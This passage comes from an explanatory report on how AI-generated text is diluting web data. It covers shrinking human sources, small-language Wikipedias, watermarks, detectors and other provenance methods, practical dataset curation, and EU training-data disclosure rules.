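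The company behind Stack Overflow disputes that the site is dying. Its head of community, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), concedes that 64% of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions, but says developers report asking harder questions and coming to the site to check AI answers. The company has also launched a test version of "Stack Overflow for Agents", where AI agents exchange knowledge and check solutions. If crawlers collect that material, a record that gives only "Stack Overflow" as the origin will no longer show whether a person wrote the answer.

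The old answers remain available, including about 36 million by programmers. But software changes, and an archive can't supply what is new, as Le's model of changing facts predicts. Programmers now ask chatbots many of their questions about new tools. Cornelißen points out that the solution then stays in one person's chat history, without the dates, comments and objections that a public thread would have collected. It is an open question whether models can make up for this by learning from documentation and code. Chatbot companies can learn from some of these conversations, but everyone else loses them as a source.

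### Fewer readers and fewer new editors

Wikipedia is in better health, though the number of people joining it has fallen. Henner (2026), in *Wikipedia at 25*, a personal essay by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the encyclopaedia, compares 2016 with 2025. Yearly page views across the Foundation's projects fell from 194 billion to 177 billion, and new registrations fell from 317,000 to 202,000 a month. The number of edits rose by 37%. Henner says that the content has never been better, but that a shrinking group of committed volunteers does more and more of the work. (Henner used Claude, an AI model, to help write and edit the essay, so a detector might well count it as AI text.)

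Some Wikipedia readers notice a mistake, correct it and become editors, so the supply of text depends partly on readership. The Wikimedia Foundation says in its 2026–27 plan that nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google, and that this traffic is now in "structural decline". In a March bulletin, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) linked the drop in readers to fewer new accounts and contributions. Human page views were 8% lower between March and August 2025 than in the same months of 2024, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. The Foundation aims to keep the drop below 10% in 2026–27, according to The Signpost (2026), the Wikipedia community's newspaper.

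People disagree about how much of this is due to AI. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, describes a University of Washington paper which found that Google's AI summaries reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by about 5%. Google disputes the measure. Henner thinks AI has sped up an older shift among younger people from reading articles to scrolling through short items. The registration figures fit this view, since they compare 2025 with a year long before chatbots.

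A curator can learn little from the number of edits about whether Wikipedia is keeping its range of subjects and viewpoints. That range may narrow even as the volume of text grows, if fewer people write more of it. It was also limited from the start. Henner notes that men from North America and Western Europe write most of the English edition, and that Hindi Wikipedia has only 160,000 articles for 600 million speakers.

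### Sources that close

Human text that is still being published can be lost to dataset curators if website owners forbid them to collect it. Owners state their wishes in robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may visit which pages, but compliance is voluntary. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains behind three widely used training datasets. In the year from 2023 to 2024, owners put more than 5% of the text in C4, one of the three, off limits to AI crawlers. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28%. When the sites' terms of service were also counted, 45% of C4 carried restrictions.

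The restrictions have since become more technical. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network serves about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for access. One motive is that crawlers send few visitors back. According to a Cloudflare figure cited by Henner, Anthropic crawled nearly 50,000 pages for each visitor it referred. Another motive is the load they put on servers. Pew Research Center reports that bots accounted for more than 88 billion page views on Wikipedia in 2025.

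Some owners would rather sell access than refuse it. According to PPC Land, the discussion site Reddit earned 36 million dollars from data licences in one quarter, compared with 549 million from advertising. It also reports that Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged unauthorised use of its posts for training. The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026) describes how Wikimedia charges companies such as Google and Meta and slows some scrapers. Wikimedia charges for fast, reliable delivery, while the articles remain free to copy. Licensed text is therefore still available for training, but sellers like Reddit provide it only to developers who can pay.

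Site owners who block crawlers also change the mix of text that everyone else collects. Suppose an open crawl contains 90 human pages and 10 synthetic ones. If the owners of 30 human pages block crawlers, the synthetic share rises from 10% to about 14%, even though the amount of human and synthetic writing hasn't changed. A rising share in Common Crawl can therefore mean more synthetic text, less accessible human text, or both. If human text has become less accessible, the remedy is to license it, because better detection of synthetic text wouldn't restore access.

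### Small-language Wikipedias

Dilution does the most damage where there was little human text to begin with. Judah (2025) describes such a case in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, written for *MIT Technology Review*. About 57,000 people speak Greenlandic. When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had studied the language, took over its Wikipedia, it had about 1,500 articles. People who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of them, and a growing number had pasted in machine translations. One article gave Canada's population as 41. Other pages contained meaningless strings of letters.

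Wehr deleted most of the articles. In 2025, he asked for the whole edition to be closed, when hardly any native speakers were contributing. Wikipedia's language committee agreed, saying that AI tools had produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

Other editions have similar problems. Volunteers for four African languages told Judah that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. In the edition for Inuktitut, a related language spoken in Canada, the magazine estimated that more than two thirds of the pages longer than a few sentences contained some machine-translated text.

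These pages matter to developers of translation systems because Wikipedia is one of the largest online collections of text in many small languages. For some languages, it is almost the only one that is easy to obtain. A translation system that learns from it also learns the mistakes of earlier systems, and volunteers then use the new system to write more articles. Venugopal and colleagues tried to break this loop with a watermark in 2011.

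Each step of the loop is plausible, but Judah's estimates come from volunteers and the magazine's own check, and they don't show how much worse the next translation system becomes. Other evidence suggests the problem extends beyond Wikipedia. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) found in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* that machine translation makes up a large part of web text in languages with little online material. Much of it was poor quality, and it came from a narrow range of simple texts that publishers had translated into many languages at once.

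The usual defences are weak here. A developer who can't read Greenlandic can't judge the articles, a quality filter needs a sample of good Greenlandic to learn from, and there is no large older archive to use instead. Wikipedia's page histories provide some evidence of origin, since they record who added each passage and when, and they tag edits made with the built-in translation tool. But text pasted in from an outside program has no tag, and developers usually download only the current version of each article, without its history, so the label "Wikipedia" makes a page look more trustworthy than it is.

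### The end of wordfreq

Synthetic text also harms people who study language but never train large models. Robyn Speer maintained wordfreq, a free software library that researchers and programmers used to look up how common words are in more than 40 languages. It combined text from Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, the open web, Twitter and Reddit so that no single kind of writing dominated. In September 2024, Speer announced that the data would stay as they were in 2021.

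Speer's notice, *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, gives both dilution and the loss of sources as reasons. The open web was now full of text from language models, which skewed the counts. The data had always contained spam, but Speer could usually recognise it, whereas model output looks like ordinary language. The notice mentions the word "delve", which ChatGPT used far more than people ever had. The two main sources of conversational language had also closed. Twitter had shut down its free data access, and Reddit had begun selling its archives at a price Speer could not pay. Speer also no longer wanted to take part in a field that generative AI had come to dominate.

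Word counts are unusually sensitive to dilution by synthetic text. Suppose people use a word once per million words and a model uses it 20 times. If 10% of the text is synthetic, the count rises to 2.9 per million. If 35% is synthetic, it rises to about 7.7. From the count alone, a reader can't tell whether people's habits or the share of synthetic text has changed. Language models start by learning such frequencies, so a small synthetic share can also distort the frequencies they learn for particular words while barely affecting test loss.

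Pew's later figures support Speer's concern. Bestvater and colleagues counted 27 words and phrases that are especially common in model output, including "delve", "tapestry" and "pivotal", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Their combined frequency rose from 12 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 26 in early 2026.

Speer doubted that anyone had reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. That doubt is reasonable for the open web as a whole, but probably too pessimistic for sources with known authors, such as transcripts of parliamentary debates. A new wordfreq could be built on those sources, though it would lack the casual language that made Twitter and Reddit valuable.

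### Has any leading model got worse?

No public evidence shows that synthetic text on the web has made a leading model worse. Pew, Dolezal's team and Graphite measured what is on the web but did not train models on it. Leading models have continued to improve as the synthetic share of the web has grown, which makes a large overall effect unlikely. Their developers filter web pages, keep older crawls and add their own data, so the training data may differ greatly from a random sample of web pages.

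A smaller effect would be hard to see from outside, because each new model is also trained with better methods and more computing power, and those gains could hide a loss from poorer web data. A fair test would compare models trained on two versions of the same 2026 web collection that differ only in how much synthetic text they contain, which requires knowing which pages are synthetic. Comparing a model trained on pages from 2021 with one trained on pages from 2026 would not isolate the effect, since the older pages also lack five years of events.

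The supply of new human text is a separate worry, and models' past improvement does little to resolve it. Dan Klein, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Axios in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) that models are capable because of what people put on the web without AI's help, and asked what would replace it if people stopped. Harm is likely to appear first in fast-changing subjects and in languages such as Greenlandic, where few people can check the output. General benchmarks in English don't measure performance in either area.

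## How can the origin of data be recorded or recovered?

A curator has to know which pages are synthetic to leave them out of a dataset or to test whether they have harmed a model. Whoever made a page may have recorded its origin at the time. Otherwise the curator has to infer it from the content, the date or a match with a known source. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) examines five families of techniques, including watermarks, metadata and detectors, and describes limitations of all five.

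### Signed metadata

The main standard for recording origin at creation comes from C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose backers include technology companies and news organisations. A camera, editing program or AI service attaches statements to a file about what made it, when, and how it was later edited. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, software combines these statements into a claim and adds a digital signature. This record, called a manifest, is usually stored in the file. Other software can check the signature, and the check fails if anyone has altered the statements.

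A valid signature doesn't show that the signed statements are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues write in the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) notes that C2PA did not design its standard to determine authenticity, and that some advocates have overstated what it delivers.

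Missing manifests are the larger problem for a curator. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload methods remove them, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), so a file without a manifest could have any origin. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a missing manifest would be suspicious only if nearly all content carried one, including content made by people. Adoption is far from that level, with manifests in 15 of 6,845 sampled images (0.22%), according to *C2PA content credentials* from the press-standards body IPTC.

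Text loses its manifest even more easily, because people copy the words without the file. Young and colleagues say that the standard suits only a few text formats that have room for metadata, such as Office documents and PDFs. For other formats, C2PA allows the manifest to be stored in a separate repository, but then someone has to match the text to its record.

C2PA has also devised a method for plain text. Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character, includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte. Software can therefore write a whole manifest as an invisible string that people copy along with the words. According to the documentation for one implementation, *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, developers should use the method only where no other is feasible. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*,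 object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for these characters. A curator who deletes invisible characters while cleaning web text would also delete the manifest.

### Dataset documentation

Documentation describes a whole dataset, rather than a single item as a manifest does. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, records a dataset's description, licence, files and structure in a way that software can read. The Data and Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for recording a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. Both work like forms, which people can leave blank or fill in incorrectly.

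Records of where a dataset came from and how it may be used are often missing or wrong. For the Data Provenance Initiative, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and compared their licences with those listed on popular hosting sites. They found omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50%. These figures cover only licences, but there is little reason to expect better records of which model wrote the text or how it was cleaned, since those details are harder to check.

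Errors also accumulate when developers build datasets from other datasets. If each of three successive teams passes on an entry correctly 80% of the time, only about half of the entries are still right after the third. Even a correct description of a dataset may contain little information about individual items. "Common Crawl, July 2026" identifies the source and collection date, but not which pages a model wrote.

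### How a text watermark works

A watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying. Language models often have several good candidates for the next word. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather continuing with "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number determines the choice. In SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Anthropic has adapted, the software derives this number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Each word is as likely as before, so readers don't notice the watermark. Someone with the key can recompute the choices and test whether the text matches them more often than it would by chance.

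The test is easier to follow in an older scheme, used in the experiments in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024). For every new token, the key and the two preceding tokens determine which quarter of the vocabulary is "green". The software then adds 3 to the score of each green token, which multiplies its odds against any non-green token by e³, or about 20. If a green token and a non-green token were equally likely, the green one is now chosen over the other about 95% of the time. But if only one token is correct and the model gives it a probability of 99.9%, it is still chosen at least 98% of the time, even if it isn't green.

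In ordinary text, about 25 of every 100 tokens are green. The probability of getting 48 or more by chance is less than one in a million, so a passage with that many almost certainly carries the watermark. Sander and colleagues reached this level of confidence with about 100 tokens.

Watermarks are weak where the model has little choice. Anthropic names short passages, factual statements and most code as examples. Editing weakens them too. In the older scheme, each result depends on three consecutive tokens, so replacing one token can spoil three results. Replacing one token in ten at random leaves about 73% of the three-token sequences intact, while replacing half leaves only about 13%. Young and colleagues say that paraphrasing can defeat every text watermark.

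Translation can make a watermark test misleading about a text's origin. If another program translates Claude's text, the watermark disappears because the program replaces every word. A person's text gains a watermark if Claude translates it, since Claude chooses every word of the translation. If Claude had translated the Portuguese nurse's health advice, the English page would test as AI text even though all the advice came from the nurse.

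Watermarks have spread quickly in 2026, mainly because EU law now requires providers to mark AI output. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, current Claude models watermark their text worldwide, though some older models may not do so reliably if developers change the sampling settings. Search Engine Journal reports that Google marks text from the Gemini app and website. The French AI company Mistral says in *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* that marking is always on in its assistant, Vibe, but off by default for developers who use its models through the API.

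Each key detects only its owner's output, as with the 2011 translation watermark, so a curator filtering a web crawl this way would need a test from every company. Anthropic has so far opened its test only to approved organisations. Using more tests also produces more false alarms. If 20 independent tests each wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, about 18% of human pages would be flagged by at least one, so each test would need a false-alarm rate far below 1%.

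### A trace in the next model

Watermarks can also reveal what data a model was trained on. Sander and colleagues used Llama 2 to generate 100,000 watermarked instructions with answers, then fine-tuned the first Llama model on mixtures of watermarked and unmarked examples. The fine-tuned model became slightly more likely to produce green tokens, the ones the watermark favors.

The usual watermark test was ineffective on the new model's output, because the model shows the preference only after word pairs that occurred in the watermarked training text. The team therefore fed watermarked text through the model and checked which token it predicted after each pair, for 225,000 tokens. They counted each combination of pair and next token only once, because counting repeats could cause strong false alarms for models that had never trained on watermarked text.

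The table shows the share of watermarked fine-tuning data at which the team found the trace, with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000.

| Access to the fine-tuned model | Tester has the watermarked text used in training | Tester doesn't have it |
|---|---|---|
| Can run it directly | 1% | 5% |
| Can only send it prompts | 1% | 10% |

Further fine-tuning on human text weakened the trace but did not remove it. In one test, the probability of seeing such a strong signal by chance rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. A watermark that depends on the previous four tokens instead of two left almost no trace, even when all the training text carried it. The team studied only fine-tuning, so a small amount of watermarked text among trillions of pretraining tokens might leave no measurable trace.

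The finding matters for Wu and colleagues' theorem, under which a model's safety depends on the training data of every model whose output it learns from. Developers rarely disclose this data in full. A company that holds a watermark key can test, without another developer's help, whether that developer's model was trained on the watermarked output, although the test doesn't identify which training items were synthetic.

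### What does a filter remove?

Most text on the web has neither a manifest nor a watermark, but a curator can run a detector on it. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, trained one on texts by people and 27 language models. It classified 94.8% of similar texts correctly. Accuracy fell to 86.1% on four kinds of human text and GPT-4 output that were not in its training data.

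GPT-4 is now an old model, and the commercial detectors in Graphite's tests did better on text from newer ones. These results may not hold for the next model, so curators have to keep measuring the detectors' accuracy.

Suppose a curator has one million pages, 10% of them synthetic, and a detector that catches 95% of synthetic pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| | Human pages | Synthetic pages | Synthetic share |
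|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 900,000 | 100,000 | 10% |
| Removed | 9,000 | 95,000 | |
| Left | 891,000 | 5,000 | 0.6% |

On average, this is worth losing 1% of the human pages. In the formula for mixtures, the penalty depends on the square of the synthetic share, so it falls by a factor of about 320 if the remaining synthetic pages have the same quality gap as those removed.

A less accurate detector would discard many more human pages. One that is right 86% of the time on both kinds of page would remove 126,000 of them and leave a synthetic share of 1.8%. The starting share also matters. If only 1% of the pages were synthetic, the better detector would remove 9,500 synthetic pages and 9,900 human ones, so more than half of what it discarded would be human. Curators should therefore hesitate to filter sources that contain little AI text.

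The lost human pages are also unlikely to be a random sample. Many detectors look for text that is very predictable to a language model, and some people write that way because they use standard forms, repeat set phrases or have a small vocabulary in a second language. Suppose 20,000 of the human pages come from such a group and the detector flags 20% of them. With the overall false-alarm rate still at 1%, the filter removes 4,000 of the group's pages and 5,000 (about 0.6%) of the other 880,000 human pages. If the group's writing was already rare in the data, the filter causes some of the loss it was supposed to prevent.

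### Testing a whole collection

Estimating how much of a source is synthetic is easier than judging each page, and it may be all a curator needs. The better detector above would flag about 1,040 of 10,000 pages sampled at random from the unfiltered collection. Correcting for its two known error rates gives a synthetic share of 10%, with a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. This estimate is accurate only if the error rates are, and they may differ between sources.

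Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose a test designed for whole collections. It needs no labels and no access to the model that wrote the text. It calculates three statistics:

- the variety of words
- how sharply frequencies fall off among rare word sequences
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable each text is, since they tend to disagree less about synthetic text.

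The score measures how far this combination lies from the values for text written before generative AI became common.

The evidence is still thin. In a test on tiny collections padded with repetitive sentences, the score rose with the share of synthetic text, but word variety alone tracked that share slightly better. Another test used four small generators, none of which resembles a leading model, and excluded related models from the scoring. The chance that a synthetic document scored higher than a human-written one ranged from 82% to 96%, depending on the generator.

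SynthSentry also shows that a single threshold can produce different false alarm rates for different kinds of text. A threshold meant to flag 5% of clean texts flagged 21% of the legal, clinical and encyclopaedic ones and none of the news. When Myakala and colleagues used a separate clean sample to set a threshold for each kind of text, the false alarm rates were between 4% and 7%. Most of these texts came from templates, so rates for real contracts or hospital notes may differ.

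The team also tried removing the most suspicious parts of a collection before fine-tuning a model on it. This did not help, because the synthetic text had not harmed the model. Removing 75% of a collection that was 70% synthetic deleted some of the facts the model was supposed to learn, and its recall fell.

### Weighting by detector scores

A filter must either keep or discard each page, even when the detector's score is inconclusive. Drayson and colleagues instead used their detector's scores as weights in a training loop. They fine-tuned small versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2 on Wikipedia text, had each model write continuations, and repeated this for nine generations. In the main experiment, each training pool was an unlabeled mix of equal parts human and synthetic text.

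If q is the detector's estimate of the probability that a text is synthetic, the method draws that text for training with a probability proportional to

(1 − q)^b,

where b is at least 1. With b = 1, a text with q = 0.1 is nine times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.9. With b = 2, it is 81 times as likely. The team drew one and a half times as many texts as the pool contained, with repeats, but used no text more than ten times.

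Drayson and colleagues define collapse as any loss of performance compared with training on the human texts alone. By that strict standard, training on the whole pool led to collapse and the weighted method prevented it. The table shows how much weighting lowered the final model's perplexity.

| Model | Sampling from all tokens | Sampling from the 50 likeliest tokens | Temperature of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
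| GPT-2 | 25.7% | 4.5% | Not tested |
| SmolLM2 | Not tested | 2.5% | 1.5% |

Three of the four gains are small, probably because the human half of the pool had already prevented most of the damage.

The weighted method outperformed a perfect filter that removed every synthetic text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful. But the weighted method drew three times as many texts as the perfect filter kept, so additional training may explain part of the difference. The generators were also small, and their text was probably easier to detect than that of current models.

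Still, the experiment is evidence that developers can take the origin of data into account without a record for every item. He and colleagues' best weights depend on developers knowing which data is human and which is synthetic. A detector's score can partly replace that knowledge, but it can't replace the human text.

### Dates and archives

Very few people published text from language models before late 2022, so an earlier date is strong evidence that a person wrote a page. The date has to come from an archive, such as Common Crawl or the Internet Archive, which stores the exact text it collected on that date. A publication date on the page may be wrong, or someone may have rewritten the page since.

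An early date does not rule out every kind of machine-made text, because machine translations and automatic transcripts were online long before chatbots. A page from 2015 may be a poor machine translation, especially if it is in a small language.

An archive's contents go out of date. If 5% of facts change each year, about 19% of the facts in a 2022 archive will be wrong after four years. Developers can reduce this problem by using old text for general knowledge of language and adding recent text from sources whose authors they know. Old text also helps to calibrate detectors and tests such as SynthSentry, but people's language changes too, so their new writing will gradually look less like the old text.

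### From a model's output back to its training text

A developer who sees a strange answer may want to know where the model learned it. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for passages of the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per answer (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

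The speed comes from an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Software can then look up a phrase much as a reader looks up a word in a dictionary. Even with 4.6 trillion entries, halving the range at each step leads to the right place in about 42 steps. The tool works as follows:

1. It finds the longest matching passage from each starting point in the answer.
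2. It keeps the passages made up of the least common tokens, about 23 for an answer of typical length.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage.
4. It ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

For most pretraining documents, the user can also see the address of the original web page.

Liu and colleagues stress that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, since the model may have learned the same thing from other texts. Another language model graded the relevance of the first document shown at an average of 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 3. The tool also misses reworded sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in code breaks long matches into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

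Tracing also requires the complete training data, which most companies keep private. Within a company, tracing could shorten investigations like OpenAI's search for the source of the goblins. But a developer who traces an error to a web page still needs one of the other methods to learn whether a model wrote that page.

### Old, new and mixed text

The methods suit different kinds of data, and none of them handles writing by people and models together well.

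| Method | Text from before late 2022 | New text | Mixed human and AI writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Rarely present | Good evidence if the signer is trustworthy and the manifest survives | Can list edits, but editing may remove it |
| Dataset documentation | Useful if the makers kept records | Best for data that developers generate themselves | Describes the process, not each passage |
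| Watermarks | Absent | Good for long, unedited text from companies that use them | Can show that a model was involved, but not how much it wrote |
| Detectors | Mostly produce false alarms | Useful for estimating shares, less certain for single pages | No clear line between editing and writing |
| Dated archives | Strongest evidence of human origin | No help | No help |
| Output tracing | Finds matching documents, not their authors | The same | The same |

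A person may outline an article, have a model draft it and then rewrite half of it, so neither "human" nor "synthetic" fits the result. Anthropic says its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited, while light proofreading may leave no detectable mark. Mistral's test may flag a whole document because of one AI-written part, so a curator who discarded everything flagged would also lose the human passages.

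Office software could record more because it runs while people write. Microsoft now adds an identifier to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that people create or edit with AI features, and the identifier stays in the file when several people edit it (Microsoft, 2026). But the identifier applies to the whole file, and Microsoft says it doesn't show who wrote each part.

The W3C AI Content Disclosure Community Group's *AI Content Disclosure for HTML* proposes labels for individual parts of a web page. A news site could mark an AI-generated summary and leave the reporter's article beside it unmarked. A crawler could then keep the article and skip the summary. The proposal is a draft outside the official HTML standard, and it depends on publishers to label their pages honestly.

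## How should datasets be curated, and who has to keep the records?

Labels, archives and detectors help only if curators use them. The findings so far support six rules, most of which cost little to follow compared with training a large model.

Curators should keep the human originals permanently, even if they train on a filtered or rephrased version. In the experiments with successive models, keeping the first dataset often made errors level off instead of continuing to grow. The originals also let curators undo their own mistakes. Storage is cheap, since 15 trillion tokens of English take up roughly 60 terabytes at about four characters per token. Meeting legal duties costs more, because a licence may expire or a person may ask to have their data removed. The curator then has to find every rephrasing of that text, so each synthetic item should carry the identifier of its source.

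Each batch of synthetic data needs only one record, which should give the generating model and its version, its base model, the prompt and a generation number. Human text is numbered 0, and a model's output is numbered one higher than the highest number in its training data. In the regression example, synthetic labels that made up half the dataset were worth keeping in the first generation but not after the fourth. The count is crude because a single synthetic page in a model's training data raises it. Companies also rarely disclose what their models trained on, so for a commercial generator a curator can often write only "at least 1".

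Curators should set the weight of each source separately instead of aiming for a total volume. They can find good weights by training small models on different mixtures, changing one source at a time and holding the amount of human data fixed. Each of Niklaus and colleagues' standard test runs took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 40,000 times as many. But the best weights for a small model may not suit a large one, so curators need to repeat the most important comparisons at a larger size.

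Test sets should consist of human text that the developers never train on, with enough examples of each rare kind to measure it separately. If a dialect makes up 0.1% of a collection, a random test set of 10,000 items contains about ten examples of it. With 400 examples, the margin of error on a pass-or-fail score is about five percentage points. Xie and Hu list other early signs to monitor, including less varied word sequences, rising probabilities for the most frequent tokens and worse results on rare names. They propose thresholds at which developers go back to an earlier model. Test sets are hard to build for small languages, because curators can hardly spare any text from training.

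Developers also need new human data, because an archive can't include changes that happened after it was collected. They can commission or license new text. Their contracts should state what help from AI is allowed, since some crowd workers have submitted model output as their own.

Curators should check both human and synthetic items with a program test, a proof checker or a human reference wherever one gives a clear answer. They should also record the verifier's training data, because repeated checking pulls a model towards what the verifier accepts. Checking takes computing time and can remove correct but unusual items.

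### One dataset from three sources

Suppose a company is assembling a trillion tokens of English text. It has 300 billion from a web archive that ends in 2021, 500 billion from a 2026 crawl of .com pages, and 200 billion that a known model rephrased from the archive. These amounts are invented. The assumption that 8% of the crawl is AI text comes from Pew's figures for .com pages. The records might look like this:

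| | Archive | 2026 crawl | Rephrased text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Site and snapshot of each page | Site and snapshot of each page | Identifier of each archived page |
| Author or generator | Mostly people, plus some machine translation | Unknown, about 8% AI | Named model, base, version and prompt |
| Date | No later than 2021 | Collected in 2026, often written earlier | Generated in 2026 from text no later than 2021 |
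| Generation | 0 for most pages | Unknown | At least 1 |
| Changes | Removal of duplicates and spam | The same, plus a detector | Rephrasing, then a check against the source |
| Licence | Terms of each site, where known | Terms of each site, including crawler rules | The archive's terms and the generator's |

Synthetic text makes up 24% of the dataset, and five sixths of that synthetic text is rephrased text. A curator who looked only at the synthetic share would therefore remove the rephrased text first.

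The formula for mixtures gives a different answer. Suppose the quality gap c² is 1 for the unlabelled AI pages and 0.01 for the rephrased text, as in the earlier worked example, and that their errors are unrelated. Each kind of text then adds a penalty equal to the square of its share of the mixture times its quality gap.

| Decision | Synthetic share of the dataset | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 24% | 0.0020 |
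| Drop the rephrased text | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Run a detector on the crawl and keep the rephrased text | 21% | 0.0004 |

The detector here catches 95% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. Using it removes more than three quarters of the penalty but barely changes the synthetic share. Dropping the rephrased text makes the synthetic share much smaller but increases the penalty, because the unlabelled AI pages then make up more of the remaining data.

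This result depends on the gaps, which a curator would have to estimate with small training runs. If the gap for the rephrased text were above about 0.02, dropping that text would give a smaller penalty than using everything.

Given the assumed gaps, the company should filter the crawl, train on the better part of the archive, and include the rephrased text alongside the originals. It needs the crawl because rephrasing the archive can't supply new facts.

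New information about the sources could change the decision:

- If the rephrasing model and the new model share a base, the company should choose a rephraser from another family, because hidden traits pass most easily between models with the same base.
- If the rephrasings leave out rare names that occur in the originals, the originals should get more weight.
- If the crawl covered .gov pages, which contain little AI text, a filter would hardly be worth running.
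- If the archive were in Greenlandic, its early date would not rule out machine translation, and a speaker of the language would have to read a sample.

### Poor text, old text and writing with AI help

Companies can follow these rules even though much human text is poor, because they can store low-quality pages without training on them. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, training on low-quality human pages alone gave the worst scores. Storing these pages is also useful because a quality filter reflects its makers' taste, and a company that deletes everything the filter rejects can't correct for that taste later.

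Old archives become outdated, and they lack writing by people who have come online since. A curator should therefore set weights by subject, rather than give an archive a high weight just because its origin is certain. An old grammar guide, for instance, should get a high weight and old tax advice a low one.

Strict rules could also exclude people who write with AI help, such as second-language speakers who have a model correct their grammar, or disabled people who find typing difficult. Their accounts are their own and may be rare in the data. How much help is acceptable depends on the dataset's purpose. A new version of wordfreq would need unaided writing, since it counts the words people use, while a collection of patients' experiences could accept heavily edited text. Curators should record the kind of help where they know it, and check whose writing a rule would remove before they apply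 it.

### What the EU requires

Curators can apply these rules to data they handle themselves. For all other data, they depend on other people's records, and lawmakers have begun to require some of those records.

In the EU, any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Companies name the large public datasets they used, state when they crawled the web, and list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content (smaller firms list fewer). If they generated or commissioned synthetic data, they name the models that produced it and link to those models' summaries where available.

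These links could help curators because, according to Wu and colleagues' theorem, a model's long-run safety depends on the training data of every model that supplies it with data. Linked summaries would let outsiders trace that data from model to model, but only as far back as the first generator without a summary. Many older generators have none, since companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

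Otherwise the template is too coarse for curation. Companies report the amount of text by ticking one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. They don't have to disclose the mix of sources, so nobody can calculate the synthetic share. The section on synthetic data also excludes the use of models to "clean or enrich" data, for example by writing descriptions of images, so a company could train an image generator on machine-written captions and report no synthetic data. Some may argue that rephrasing is enrichment too. Companies also don't have to estimate how much model output their crawlers collect by accident.

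The template is coarse partly because its main intended users are copyright holders and other people with legal claims, and partly because the Commission wanted to protect trade secrets. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges when holding companies to account would require precise figures for size, composition and provenance.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a survey by a research group in Dublin, lists 80 summaries and 46 models that seem to need one but have none. The group had graded 64 of the summaries by early December. PleIAs, the company behind SYNTH, received the best grades, with an A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summaries received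 C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

AIAL grades the public summaries mainly from the viewpoint of people whose rights may be affected, but some of its complaints also matter to curators. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) notes that none of the companies had listed the websites they crawled, and that most name Common Crawl without saying which version they used. The version matters because older ones contain far less AI text. The blogger Maynard observes that every company ticks the box for publicly available datasets, so readers learn almost nothing from it.

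### Rules for marking AI output

A second EU duty, Article 50(2) of the AI Act, requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026, while a late amendment gave those already on the market until 2 December. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on 2 August that the new obligations had taken effect. A code of practice explains how to comply, but Cobalt, another law firm, notes that it is voluntary.

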